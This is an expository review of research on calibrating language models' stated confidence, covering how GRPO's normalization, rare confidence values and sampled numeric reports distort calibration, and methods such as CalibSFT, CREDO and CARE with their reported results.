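Even a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trace one such distortion to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

They study events that are random even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group has two forecasts, 70% and 90%. Both forecasts are scored against the same yes-or-no outcome. The rewards below are negative squared errors.

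| Outcome | Reward, 70% forecast | Reward, 90% forecast | Advantage after division, 70% | Advantage after division, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70% of the time) | −0.09 | −0.01 | −1 | +1 |
| Does not happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.81 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast has the higher average reward because its large advantage when the event doesn't happen outweighs its smaller but more frequent disadvantage when it does. Division makes the two differences the same size, so only their frequency matters, and the 90% forecast then has the higher average. By the same logic, 99% would score higher than 90% in the next comparison.

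Bereket and Leskovec tested this with a reward based on the logarithmic score. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO moved every forecast to the lowest allowed value if the true probability was below 50% and to the highest if it was above. ECE was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Their calculations suggest the same bias for a reward based on squared error, but they did not train any models with that reward.

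They did not test mathematics, where the effect is usually different because attempts at the same problem can have different outcomes. If a group contains both right and wrong attempts, the same standard deviation applies to all of them, so the division doesn't change the balance between the two kinds of error. The distortion returns when every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails. Suppose a model always solves seven of ten problems and always fails the other three, but can't tell which are which. The calibrated report is 70% for each problem, but with the division, training pushes the reports up on seven problems and down on three with equal force. Confidence then drifts towards 100%, as in the table.

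Damani and colleagues omit the division, as Finlay and colleagues do. DCPO keeps the division and applies it separately to the confidence reward, so DCPO could be subject to this effect.

### Reports stuck on a few high values

Even when the reward is sound, models tend to write only a few confidence values during training and so learn little about the others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (autumn 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses to mathematics problems. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly switched among the same few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

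The paper's explanation is that rare reports get weak updates. If the model writes value i with probability πᵢ, the gradient for that value is

πᵢ × (expected reward for value i − average expected reward)

A model that almost always reports the wrong confidence is hard to correct, because the gradient toward a better report is small when the model rarely writes that report. Suppose the right report is 60%, but the model writes 95% in 99 of 100 cases and 60% in the other one. The gradient toward 60% is about 0.0012. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the gradient would be about 0.031, or 25 times larger.

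The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The base model generates 50 responses to each problem. The target confidence for a response is halfway between the problem's success rate and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is correct and 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are correct, the target is 80% for a correct response and 30% for a wrong one. Training uses equal numbers of responses for each target value, so low and middle values become common. The model learns to state its confidence from all responses but learns reasoning only from correct ones.

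| Measure | Mathematics, RLCR | Mathematics, CalibSFT then RLCR | Other tasks, RLCR | Other tasks, CalibSFT then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.3% | 67.2% | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| AUROC | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.694 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC with four other calibration rewards, including DCPO. When fine-tuning was not followed by reinforcement learning, AUROC on the other tasks fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

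### Noise from sampled numbers

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* traces part of the problem to the practice of writing confidence as text. The model samples the number, so it can report different values after the same reasoning. If the reports have mean m and variance v, their expected squared error against a target t is

(m − t)² + v

A model that writes 50% and 70% equally often when the target is 60% has the right average but an extra error of 0.01. It can remove this error by writing 60% every time. In practice, the trained models used so few different numbers that right and wrong answers often received the same one. Sampling also makes training less direct, because the reward depends only on how good the chosen number was and doesn't show how to adjust the probabilities behind it.

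The paper's method, CREDO, replaces the number with two reserved tokens, H and L. The confidence is

P(H) / [P(H) + P(L)]

The confidence value in CREDO can vary continuously and is the same every time for a given trace. CREDO trains it directly by regression towards a target that combines the attempt's own result with the group's success rate. It also gives more weight to attempts whose results differ most from the model's confidence, such as wrong answers given with high confidence.

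In one training run of Qwen3-8B on mathematics, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. RLCR averaged 68.2% accuracy over three runs, with an ECE of 0.159 and an AUROC of 0.831. CREDO was also better calibrated when models were trained on code and tested on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.117 compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

Finer confidence values also help users who want to accept only the most reliable answers. On mathematics, CREDO offered 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. Among the most confident half of the mathematics answers, 1.4% were wrong with CREDO and 4.8% with RLCR. On code, the corresponding error rates were 11.5% and 19.1%. Reading CREDO's confidence requires access to token probabilities, which aren't needed when a model reports its confidence as text.

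Sampling noise is only part of the problem with written confidence scores. Replacing each sampled score in the older methods with its average over the model's possible digits improved AUROC, but ECE remained well above CREDO's.

### Comparing answers across questions

Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that Qwen2.5-7B still reported mostly high confidence after RLCR, nearly always in round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.9. Giving many answers the same confidence can lower coverage at 5% risk, the measure they used. This is the largest share of answers a user can accept by setting a confidence threshold, with at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong. If a model's highest confidence is 0.9 and 6% of its answers at 0.9 are wrong, no threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, and coverage is zero.

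They attribute the problem to rewards that score each answer in isolation, which they say pushes confidence towards 0 or 1. Under the RLCR reward formula, however, a model that can't tell whether an answer is right earns the most on average by reporting the true probability that it is right, which contradicts part of their explanation. Confidence does cluster as they observed, but the difficulty of learning rare values explains this better than the reward does.

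The CARE method pools 384 answers from different questions during training. For each of several risk levels, it finds the confidence threshold τ that would accept the most answers. A correct answer earns a reward if its confidence is above τ and a penalty if it is below, and the reverse applies to a wrong answer. The reward or penalty grows with the distance between the confidence and τ. Two further rewards encourage the model to use the whole confidence scale and to avoid repeating the same numbers.

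| Training data | Test questions | Coverage at 5% risk, RLCR | Coverage at 5% risk, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects, including mathematics | 12.3% | 23.6% |

Coverage at 5% risk rose from 0.8% to 42.4% on mathematics partly because this measure can change abruptly. For example, a Gemma model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had no coverage on that dataset at 5% risk, but 92.3% at 10% risk. On mathematics, the error averaged over all risk levels also fell, from 19.3% to 12.5%. Without the threshold rewards, coverage at 5% risk fell to 16.3%, so variety alone did not produce the full gain.

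Higher coverage doesn't mean that CARE's confidence scores are calibrated. For a fixed threshold, if an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, CARE's threshold reward is highest on average when the model reports 100% confidence. The full method also includes a squared-error term, but removing it had little effect on coverage. A user can therefore rely on CARE to rank answers, but would have to check its percentages against actual results before treating them as probabilities.
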